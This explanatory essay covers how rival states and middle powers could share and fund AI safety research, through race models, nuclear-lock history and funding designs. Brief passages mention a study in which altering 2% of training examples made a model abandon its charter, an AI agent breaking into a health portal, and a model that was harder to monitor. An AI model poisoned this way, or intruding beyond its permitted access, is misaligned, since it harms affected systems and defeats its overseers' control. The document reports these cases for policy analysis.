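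Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to push for a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", although his government remains a member of the Network.

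## Can rival states share safety research without helping each other compete?

The US government was willing to keep new American models from British testers, so it is unlikely to give them to Chinese testers. Rivals could still share a great deal, from published methods to warnings about accidents. Whether they should share a particular item depends on how much it would help the other side build more capable AI, and how much it would reduce the risk of an accident that both sides fear.

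Some safety methods make a model more useful as well as safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches the model to follow ordinary instructions, which is much of what makes a chatbot worth paying for.

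Other research reveals weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In the midtraining study funded by the Alignment Project, a model mostly stopped following its charter after researchers changed 2% of its practice examples. Developers need to know this, but it also helps anyone who wants to sabotage a model by corrupting a little of its training data. Such research is called dual-use because its results can serve harmful or competitive ends as well as protective ones. Joint testing can also give away secrets, because each side sees some of the other's methods, software and computers, whatever the test results.

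### Does safety improve when capability does?

The best-known evidence that safety and capability are hard to separate comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety scores with general capability across dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks. For many of the benchmarks, the correlation was high.

Suppose a safety benchmark tests models on common misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only 10% of their brains. A bigger model trained on more text gets more of these questions right, even if nobody has done any safety research on it. A company could then describe an ordinary upgrade as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They also point out that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, because random scores would have a low correlation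 too.

If a government pays researchers to raise scores on such a benchmark, their easiest route may be to make the model more capable, and publishing the method would then help rivals compete. But a correlation between models is weak evidence about the effects of any one project. Even if bigger models know more about misconceptions, a technique for making a model more truthful wouldn't necessarily make it better at breaking into computers.

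The answer also depends on the measure, since GPT-6 Astra did better than its less capable predecessor on misaligned outcomes but was harder to monitor. This is limited evidence, from two models made by one company, but it suggests that research on monitoring is a better candidate for sharing than research on a problem that shrinks anyway as models improve.

### Four risks and four areas of research

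Bucknall and colleagues propose judging a joint project more directly, by four risks. The project might advance the world's most capable AI, which a state could dislike even if both sides gained equally. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the defences of a power grid. Finally, it might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

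They apply these tests to four areas where cooperation has started or has prominent supporters.

| Area | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power went into training one | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and pay people to find flaws |
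| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | One side shapes the rules to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | A rival uses them to build more capable or harmful systems | Share general testing software, but no computing power |
| Evaluations | Testers reveal how to get the most out of a model, or how real networks are defended | Test for false or biased answers |

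They consider verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. They don't rank the areas within each pair, and they don't think rivals should avoid the harder two.

A shared definition of an AI incident is a good example of low-risk work. Suppose American and Chinese officials agree that an agent entering a computer system without permission is an incident, and that each government will report serious ones within a day. They can write this agreement without access to a model and without teaching anyone how to build one. The main danger is that one side drafts the definition to exclude its own companies' failures. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies have used international standards to their own advantage in this way, although the most influential standards bodies still work well.

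Joint testing of a model's hacking ability is much riskier. Testers have to work out how to get the model's best performance, and the same techniques can improve the product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A good test also lets anyone trying to build a hacking tool measure their progress. A realistic test requires knowledge of how real networks are defended, and running it together may give each side access to the other's systems.

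The comparison rests on judgement, not measurements, and leaves out how much good cooperation in each area would do. None of the 22 researchers lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, so the comparison mostly reflects what people in Western countries think a rival could safely see.

The areas are also too broad to guide a funding decision. Testing for biased answers carries little risk, even though it belongs to the harder pair. Checking how a data centre uses its chips is in the easier pair, but some methods require detailed knowledge of the hardware, which the United States is trying to keep from China. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge both points. A government would do better to apply their four tests to each project than to approve or ban a whole area.

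### What models of a race predict

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing.

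A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before its rival would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake. When e is 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to cut safety so far.

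The table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams in this model, depending on what they know.

| What each team knows | Capability from 0 to 1, e = 1 | Capability from 0 to 1, e = 0.5 | Capability from 0 to 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either team | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In all three columns, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which is the surprising result the paper is known for. But real developers know roughly how good their own models are. Sharing information about capability would move them from the second row to the third, where the risk can stay the same, fall or rise. In the model, openness about capability can therefore increase risk, but this is not a general reason for secrecy.

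Sharing a safety method is different from sharing information about capability. In later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, the effect of sharing depends on the trade-off between safety and performance. The earlier model can illustrate this with an added term, k, for the progress a team gives up per unit of safety. The leader's safety level is then Δ/(ke). With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 and k at 1, the chance of disaster is 80%, as before. If both teams adopt a shared method that halves k, the leader can double its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

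If the method also helps the weaker team catch up, some of this benefit disappears. When the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level returns to 0.2 and the risk to 80%. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the risk rises to 90%. In this model, sharing reduces the risk only if it cuts what a team must give up for safety by a larger proportion than it cuts the lead. A method that halves that sacrifice and shrinks the lead by 10% is well worth sharing.

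Nobody knows the true values of k and e, and the formula assumes a single race with one winner, no accidents short of total disaster, and teams that can't negotiate or punish each other. In reality, smaller accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in give developers and governments a chance to learn before a worse one. The formula is still useful for checking claims that sharing is safe or dangerous, because it shows which quantities those claims depend on.

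### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice during the Cold War. It had developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a strong interest in the Soviet Union having good locks too. But explaining the locks in too much detail might have revealed how American weapons worked.

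In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic lock designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

The second condition is the more useful one for AI. Some safety ideas are equally easy to separate from the system they protect. A developer can explain in a short paper that a second program should monitor an agent and stop it when it leaves its permitted network. A rival can then build its own version. A monitor that must be trained on thousands of private records from a frontier model is much harder to share, because the records show what the model can do.

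A rival gains more from an AI safeguard than from a lock on a bomb, because a safeguard can make an AI system easier to sell and safer to use in an army, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The case is also a single success, so it shows that helping an enemy can sometimes be worthwhile, but not how often the United States considered similar offers and decided against them.

Cold War rivals also worked together on verification. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, which helped both governments trust the methods for enforcing limits on tests. The later Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of limited resolution, which could show troop movements but not finer detail. The treaty is a good model for inspecting data centres, but such arrangements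 may not last. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed a year later.

### The security case against sharing

American officials who oppose sharing start from the fact that their country is ahead, and they see protecting that lead as a safety policy in itself. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. A shared method that saves a Chinese developer a few months would therefore help it a lot, and nobody could take the method back. The race model supports this concern, because a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken.

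Earlier cooperation did transfer skills. Bucknall and colleagues report that American joint ventures significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry, notably in semiconductors. They also note that Microsoft's research laboratory in China produced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. None of these projects was about safety, but they show how hard it is to predict where knowledge from a joint project will end up.

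Sharing also exposes weaknesses. If an American institute tells its Chinese counterpart how to get past a model's safeguards, China could use the method against American companies before they fix the flaw. Joint software might contain a backdoor that nobody finds for years. China would face the same dangers from the United States, so each side has reason to hold back its best work and share something harmless instead.

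These objections are convincing for joint tests of unreleased frontier models and for any research that needs access to chips or classified networks. They are much less convincing for published ideas, which Chinese scientists can read whether or not the two governments cooperate, so refusing to discuss them protects very little. The objections are also weakened because a lead improves safety only if the leading developers use it to be more careful, and nothing forces them to.

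### The security case for sharing

Accidents with AI can cross borders, so rival states have a stake in each other's safety work. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as one did with Australia's health portal, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports Christopher LaRoche's point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither government has a clear way to convince the other that it did not mean to attack. Better control of agents in both countries would reduce the risk of such a crisis, and a warning system would make one less dangerous.

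The race model also supports this side. If contact between the two governments lowered enmity from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a given lead could maintain twice as much safety, up to the maximum. A few meetings probably could not change attitudes that much. But sharing a method that makes safety slow development less has the same effect in the model, and it requires no trust once the method is public.

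American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety, and stopping them would harm research. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and still held that position in 2025, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so the harm would be limited. But the American investigations of medical researchers with Chinese ties harmed American science, and similar pressure on AI researchers could do the same.

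These arguments are strongest for research that prevents accidents, which hurt both sides, and weaker for research that prevents deliberate misuse. Chinese and American developers both want their agents to stay under control, but their governments may each want AI that can attack the other's networks, and neither will share research that would stop its own weapons from working. The arguments also assume that the recipient will use what it learns. A developer that ignores published safety methods now will probably ignore the same methods when they arrive through an official channel.

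### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The governments have made much less progress than the researchers. Chinese and US officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. They held another dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, although Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this later meeting as the first. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) reports that the US trade representative said export controls on advanced chips, the most contentious subject, were not on the agenda.

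Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later, where they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and promised further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House expected the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government "in November". Exchanging views commits neither country to joint research or spending.

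Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went a little further on 10 November, when he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Evaluation is one of the two riskier areas, but officials can describe how they organise a test without revealing the questions or the techniques that get the best results.

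The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a restriction China opposed. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement, so it is a weak commitment.

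The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

The incident channel also needs rules before it can work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other, and would probably need technical staff. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary, calls for much the same: a definition of a serious risk, a deadline for reporting, a list of what to share and a consequence for failing to report. Since commentators on both sides want similar rules, drafting them should be feasible, but getting a government to admit an embarrassing failure within the deadline will be harder.

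It is unclear who would do the technical work. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, but neither runs a body that tests models. The American centre tests models, but its leadership is unstable. A request to the China AI Safety and Development Association might have to pass through several of its member institutions.

A think tank under China's industry ministry also published a set of voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round. Developers from several countries made similar promises at the Seoul summit in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues see a role for governments in setting the criteria for judging such promises and making sure companies keep them. Comparing the Chinese and Seoul commitments would be a cheap first project that requires no access to anyone's models.

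The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* goes further and asks for work on tools to slow AI development. If the United States and China agreed to a slowdown, each would need proof that the other was complying, because a country that secretly continued would gain the lead. One approach is to verify how much computing power a developer uses for training. Methods for this are at an early stage, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and would have to resist physical tampering with the chips.

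Rivals have good reason to develop these tools together, since neither would trust equipment that the other had designed alone. The research is also fairly safe to share, because proving how much computing power a developer used doesn't show anyone how to use that power better. Public money would matter more here than in most safety research, because few companies would pay to develop a device meant to limit their growth.

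## What form could shared funding take?

Whether countries develop such tools with a rival or only with allies, they have to settle who pays, who chooses the projects and who owns the results. They can organise the funding in four main ways. They can keep separate national programmes but agree on who studies what. They can pay into a common fund and choose its projects jointly. They can build a single international laboratory, or they can each promise to spend a certain amount at home.

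| Form | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Who owns the results | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned national programmes | Each country, for its own researchers | Each country, within an agreed division of work | Usually the researchers' institutions | It stops doing its part |
| Common pot | All members, in agreed amounts | A joint panel | Usually the researchers, sometimes with a licence for the funders | It skips the next round, but honours existing grants |
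| International laboratory | All members, often by a formula in a treaty | A director and a council of members | The laboratory, or its members jointly | It gives notice, and may still owe money |
| National spending targets | Each country, at home | Each country | Whoever national rules specify | It misses the target |

Existing schemes often mix these forms. The Alignment Project, for example, takes joint applications, as a common pot would, but lets each funder use its own criteria.

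### Dividing the work

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, is the best-known success of aligned national programmes. The US government planned to spend about $3 billion on it over 15 years, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, paid for most of the British work. Twenty centres in six countries divided up the chromosomes. The Sanger Centre near Cambridge sequenced almost a third of the genome, and Chinese centres sequenced about 1%. The project had no central budget, but from 1996 the main centres followed a common rule to post new stretches of DNA sequence online within 24 hours. Everyone could therefore see what was finished and what was missing, and no centre could use the others' data while withholding its own.

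Institutes could divide up safety testing in much the same way and post their results soon after each test. This needs no treaty, so it could start quickly. If one country dropped out, the others would notice and could take over its tests.

Alignment research suits this model less well than genome sequencing did. The genome had a known length, so the centres could tell how much work remained, and they could check overlapping stretches of DNA against each other. Nobody has a complete list of alignment problems or a way to tell when one is solved. Requiring release within 24 hours would also be reckless for some results, such as a new way around a model's safeguards.

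The two fields also differ in what public researchers can buy. When the company Celera began a rival genome project in 1998, it used the same commercial sequencing machines as the public project. A university can't buy an unreleased frontier model to study.

### Promising to spend

A spending target deals with free riding but not with duplication, because each government still chooses its own projects. Targets also have a poor record in research. In 2002 EU leaders aimed to raise spending on research and development to 3% of GDP by 2010, but it was still about 2.2% in 2023.

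NATO did better with its target of 2% of GDP for defence. Three members met it in 2014, and NATO estimated that 23 of 32 did in 2024. But much of the increase came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so fear of an attack probably raised spending more than the target did. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect on safety budgets, with or without a target.

The British institute's £60 million a year is about 0.002% of British GDP. If the United States adopted the same target rate, it would have to spend about $580 million a year, or 58 times what Congress allowed the American centre for 2026. American officials could count the safety research that DARPA and the National Science Foundation already fund, but nobody could say whether that closed the gap, because governments have no common definition of what counts. Governments would have to agree on a definition before setting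 a target, or they could meet it by relabelling existing work.

### Real and virtual pots

In a real common pot, one country's money can pay another country's researchers. According to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, a guide for European research agencies, members send their contributions to a central office, which pays the winning teams and monitors their work, and members have to accept the joint panel's decisions whatever the winners' nationality. In a virtual common pot, a single panel still ranks all the applications, but each country pays only its own researchers.

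*Joint programming in European science and technology policy* (Hünermund and Licht, 2016) reports that about 80% of Europe's joint research programmes use virtual pots. With a virtual pot, ministers don't have to justify sending taxpayers' money to foreign universities, members may not need to change their laws, and there is less room for free riding.

The disadvantage is that a good project can fail because one country has run out of money. Suppose France, Japan and Canada each put $2 million into a fund for alignment research. Every project joins teams from two countries, and each team costs $1 million. A panel ranks four proposals.

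| Rank | Teams | Real pot | Virtual pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France and Japan | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | France and Canada | Funded | Funded |
| 3 | France and Japan | Funded | Passed over, because France has no money left |
| 4 | Japan and Canada | Not funded, because the pot is empty | Funded |

Both pots spend $6 million on three projects, but the virtual pot funds the fourth-best proposal instead of the third-best. Japan had the money for its half of the third-best project but couldn't use it there. The advantage of the virtual pot is that each country's researchers receive exactly the $2 million their government paid in. Under the real pot, French teams would receive $3 million and the Canadian team only $1 million. Without a fourth proposal worth funding, the virtual pot would have left $2 million unspent.

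Suppose a foundation adds $2 million. If the three countries divide it equally, each gets an extra $667,000, which is not enough for another team. France still can't join the third project, and none of the gift is spent. If the panel can spend the $2 million on any team, it can fund one more French team and one more Japanese team, and all four projects go ahead. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* warns of the same problem with EU money. Dividing it in strict proportion gives each country a fixed return but can mean fewer projects are funded.

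ERA-LEARN (2015) lists several ways European funders have found to reduce these gaps, such as limiting how many proposals one applicant can join, limiting how many proposals reach the final stage, and increasing national budgets after the first stage. Two thirds of the joint programmes that answered its survey also put part of their EU money into a "balancing" pot. A foundation's contribution to an AI safety fund could serve the same purpose, and foundations are well suited to this because they have no taxpayers to satisfy.

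A central contribution may also draw in national money. ERA-LEARN's *The ERA-NET scheme from FP6 to Horizon 2020* estimates that each euro of EU support for networks of national funders led to almost six euros of public money for cross-border projects in one EU research programme, and more than ten in the next. In the later programme, networks continuing from the earlier one raised over 16 euros per euro, compared with seven for new networks. The figures don't show how much of this money was new, since a ministry could have moved it from a domestic scheme. The continuing networks may also have raised more partly because weaker ones had already closed. Still, the gap is one more reason to regret that the Alignment Project's second round never opened.

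### Getting back what you paid in

A virtual pot guarantees that each member gets back roughly what it pays, which European officials call *juste retour*, or fair return. Large engineering projects often apply the same principle to contracts. The European Space Agency, for example, tries to place contracts in each member state in proportion to its contribution. Governments like this because they can tell voters that the money supports jobs at home. But the agency may have to choose a worse supplier, or split a job among several countries when one company could do it more cheaply.

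The best estimate of what fair return costs comes from Eurostars, a programme for small companies in 33 countries with a budget of €472 million between 2008 and 2013. Some good projects went unfunded only because their country's money had run out, so economists could compare similarly ranked companies that did and didn't get grants. Grants to higher-ranked projects created more jobs. As a result, Hünermund and Licht report, each job the programme created cost 27% more than it would have under a real shared pot.

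It is hard to know how far this applies to alignment. The number of jobs at a small company is a poor measure of the quality of its research. If panels can't tell good alignment proposals from mediocre ones, replacing the third-best with the fourth-best does almost no harm. But if a handful of exceptional projects produce most of the progress, the loss from missing one could be far greater than 27%.

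Fair return may still be worth the extra cost. When each job costs 27% more, the same budget buys 21% fewer jobs. Governments would therefore get better results from a virtual pot if insisting on a real one would make them cut their contributions by more than 21%. Many might well cut that much, given how few have put money into a joint fund.

A shared fund can spend part of its money on the best projects in any country and return the rest to the countries that paid it. The European Commission provided a quarter of the Eurostars budget. In a simulation that Hünermund and Licht describe, spending that quarter on the best remaining projects, wherever they were, would have avoided a large part of the extra cost. This mixed design looks like the best one for a first international fund on AI safety.

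### Sharing one machine

CERN, near Geneva, has about 25 member states, which together pay roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. Each member's share depends on its national income, so Germany pays about a fifth. Every member has one vote on the governing council, which makes it harder for the biggest payers to steer the laboratory. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. A member can leave by giving notice, which normally takes effect at the end of the following year. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

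CERN's members share a machine that lasts for decades. The council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it first ran in 2008, and physicists expect to use it into the 2040s. AI chips are out of date within a few years, and researchers can use them without moving into a shared building. A researcher in Lisbon can rent time on chips in Norway. According to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, Nvidia's promised computing time will come through British cloud providers, and some of it will go to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

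Training a frontier model from scratch would be more like building a collider. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the leading training run at about $500 million in 2025 and projects $6.6 billion in 2028, roughly four times CERN's annual income. It warns that these projections, which leave out salaries, are unreliable. Some safety questions, such as whether a model trained differently from the start would be easier to control, may require a run like this. But most safety research uses existing models, so it needs access to them and moderate computing power.

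ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows the risk of having members contribute parts instead of money. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States cover about 9% each. They provide around nine tenths of this as finished components. Every member wanted its own industry to learn the technology, so six of them made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. South Korea and Europe each built parts of the reactor's steel vessel, but the edges of the first parts did not fit together accurately enough to weld and needed long repairs.

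When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to build ITER for about €5 billion and switch it on in 2016. Cost estimates have since passed €20 billion. Under a 2024 plan, research would start in 2034 and operation with the full fusion fuel in 2039. Some of the overrun and delay arose because nobody had built such a reactor before and the pandemic closed factories. Contributions in kind added to the problem because they left the central organisation responsible for a machine whose parts it didn't buy and whose suppliers it couldn't easily replace.

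Contributions in kind would cause less trouble in AI safety because they don't have to fit together precisely. Kenya could translate a set of test questions, for example, while Japan provides computing time. Valuing them is the bigger concern, because a government can count old computers or unwanted cloud credits at full price. Members would need an independent valuation, or a rule that each pays a minimum share in cash.

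ITER is also much harder to leave than CERN. Members had to stay for at least ten years, the host can't withdraw at all, and a member that leaves must still pay its share of construction. These terms protect the remaining members from paying for a half-finished building. A research fund that buys no buildings can make leaving much easier, for example by requiring departing members to pay only for grants they have already approved.

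### Proposals for a "CERN for AI safety"

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the idea of a CERN for AI to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who wanted ambitious basic research with results that the whole world could share. People have since used the phrase for different kinds of institution. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a centre that provides computing for any large AI project, one that works on problems such as clean energy, and one that studies how to understand and control AI systems. A government that endorses "a CERN for AI" may therefore be agreeing to build more capable models, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety researcher means by the phrase.

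*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the most careful account, describing four possible bodies. A commission would establish what experts agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that can't afford it. An "AI Safety Project" would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models. The International AI Safety Report now does much of the commission's job, and the Network does a little of the governance organisation's work on standards, but nobody has built the other two.

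The Safety Project would obtain models through agreements with developers. It would publish its safety findings, and members could own or cheaply license any commercially valuable inventions. Ho and colleagues expect it to start with the governments and companies most worried about AI risk and to admit more countries later. They hope its prestige and equipment would attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety. But they do not endorse it, because they are unsure it would be the most effective way to make progress.

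The most serious objection is that a shared laboratory would depend on companies for access to their models. Researchers with deep access to a model could copy it, or learn enough about its design to build a similar one, so developers have good reason to refuse such access. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership and giving each team only the access it needs. Testers can often work through the same interface that customers use. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the model itself, but not always the newest one. A laboratory could therefore do useful work on older or freely available models without anyone's permission.

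A jointly funded laboratory could check a new frontier model before release only if the developer and its government both agreed. The US government blocked British testing in 2026, which shows how quickly that agreement can be withdrawn. A treaty that included the United States might give the laboratory firmer rights than Britain had, but the US government would be unlikely to give up control over the models it considers most sensitive.

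A new laboratory might also take safety researchers away from the companies whose models they are trying to make safe. Four of the eleven people who raised this concern in the 2023 paper worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the problem firsthand but also had an interest in keeping their colleagues. The eleven propose letting company researchers hold a second post at the laboratory. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends the same arrangement, partly because leading developers might do less safety research of their own once a public body was doing it. This would be another example of crowding out, and it would be hard to detect while developers keep their safety budgets secret.

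Slow set-up is a problem even when a project goes well. European scientists proposed what became CERN in 1949, twelve states founded it in 1954, and its first accelerator ran in 1957. The American and Soviet leaders backed the idea behind ITER in 1985, but its members did not sign the final agreement until 2006. A laboratory that matched CERN's pace would begin work eight years after it was proposed, and eight years ago GPT-2 did not exist. Founders could save time by renting offices and computers and starting with a contract between a few existing institutes, but a contract would protect them less than a treaty.

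Whoever hosts or pays for the laboratory may try to control it. A host government can refuse visas to researchers from countries it dislikes, and a large payer can threaten to leave if the laboratory embarrasses one of its companies. Giving each member one vote, as CERN does, helps with formal decisions but not with such threats. A multi-year budget and a guaranteed right to publish would help more.

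Putting everything in one place also concentrates risk. A single building with valuable models and many of the field's best people is an obvious target for spies, and a single director could commit everyone to the wrong research agenda. On the other hand, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that if every additional frontier developer creates new safety and security risks, one international project could be safer than several national ones. But this holds only if the joint project replaces the national ones. The United States and China show no sign of giving up their own developers, so a joint project is likelier to add another developer to the existing ones.

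### A coalition of middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes Yoshua Bengio, propose that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. The countries would run a few shared facilities. Each would contribute cash, computers, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion to its contribution. Professional managers would make daily decisions so that members wouldn't have to agree on everything. The main aim is independence, since a country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it. The group presents safety as a selling point and a way to attract researchers who distrust the big companies.

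The coalition looks short of computing power. By the proposal's figures, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 advanced chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000, or 7% as much. The plan relies on large new European data centres, each with at least 100,000 chips, which were expected by 2027. The European Commission only invited bids for them in July 2026, so that date now looks optimistic. Most of the chips would also be American, which leaves the coalition exposed to the US government, from which it wants to be independent.

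Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about people, because 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the two leaders. But that count includes anyone born in one of those countries who has spent their whole career in California. It shows that many researchers have ties elsewhere, but not how many would move.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues against trying to match the leaders in AI. The EU's programme for its new data centres aims at about €30 billion of public and private money, a small fraction of what the largest American technology companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. European countries also disagree over who will pay, who will host the machines and whose companies will benefit. Disputes like these produced the fair-return rules of earlier projects, and settling them takes time that countries already behind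 don't have.

American pressure is another danger. Brookings expects Washington to respond to even a modest coalition, for example by attaching conditions to chip exports. It cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that tells countries in American-led AI partnerships not to join "duplicative" initiatives whose expectations conflict with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. The US government had already shown its power over access to AI in June, when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's latest models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

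The proposal's deeper problem for safety is that a coalition that reached the frontier would be another competitor, under the same pressure as the companies to release models early. Its members might handle that pressure better because they would not need to make a profit. But they would have told their voters that the money was for catching up, so they would still have a political reason to compete.

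A coalition that funded only safety research would avoid most of these problems. A budget of $200 million a year would be less than the cost of one leading training run, and Germany would pay about $40 million of it if members used CERN's shares. Researchers could study Chinese models that anyone can download, which Brookings describes as close to the frontier and very cheap to obtain. The coalition would have less bargaining power than one with its own frontier model, but the US government would have less reason to object.

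Some political leaders are interested in working together. In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, called for mandatory testing and asked UN members to consider a new institution to set standards and verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The statement covers oversight and doesn't commit anyone to funding research. Canada's AI minister has since called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Chatham House would like Britain to lead the coordination. A safety fund would certainly be weaker without Britain, which has the best-funded institute.

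Much of the detailed planning has yet to happen, and for now a philanthropy is paying for some of it. Through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis Foundation is offering around $10 million for work on what middle powers could do, mostly in grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. It suggests that these countries could test models independently and act as neutral parties in checking international agreements. Checking agreements would suit a small coalition particularly well, because a Swiss or Singaporean laboratory could start building neutral inspection equipment before the United States and China have a treaty to enforce.
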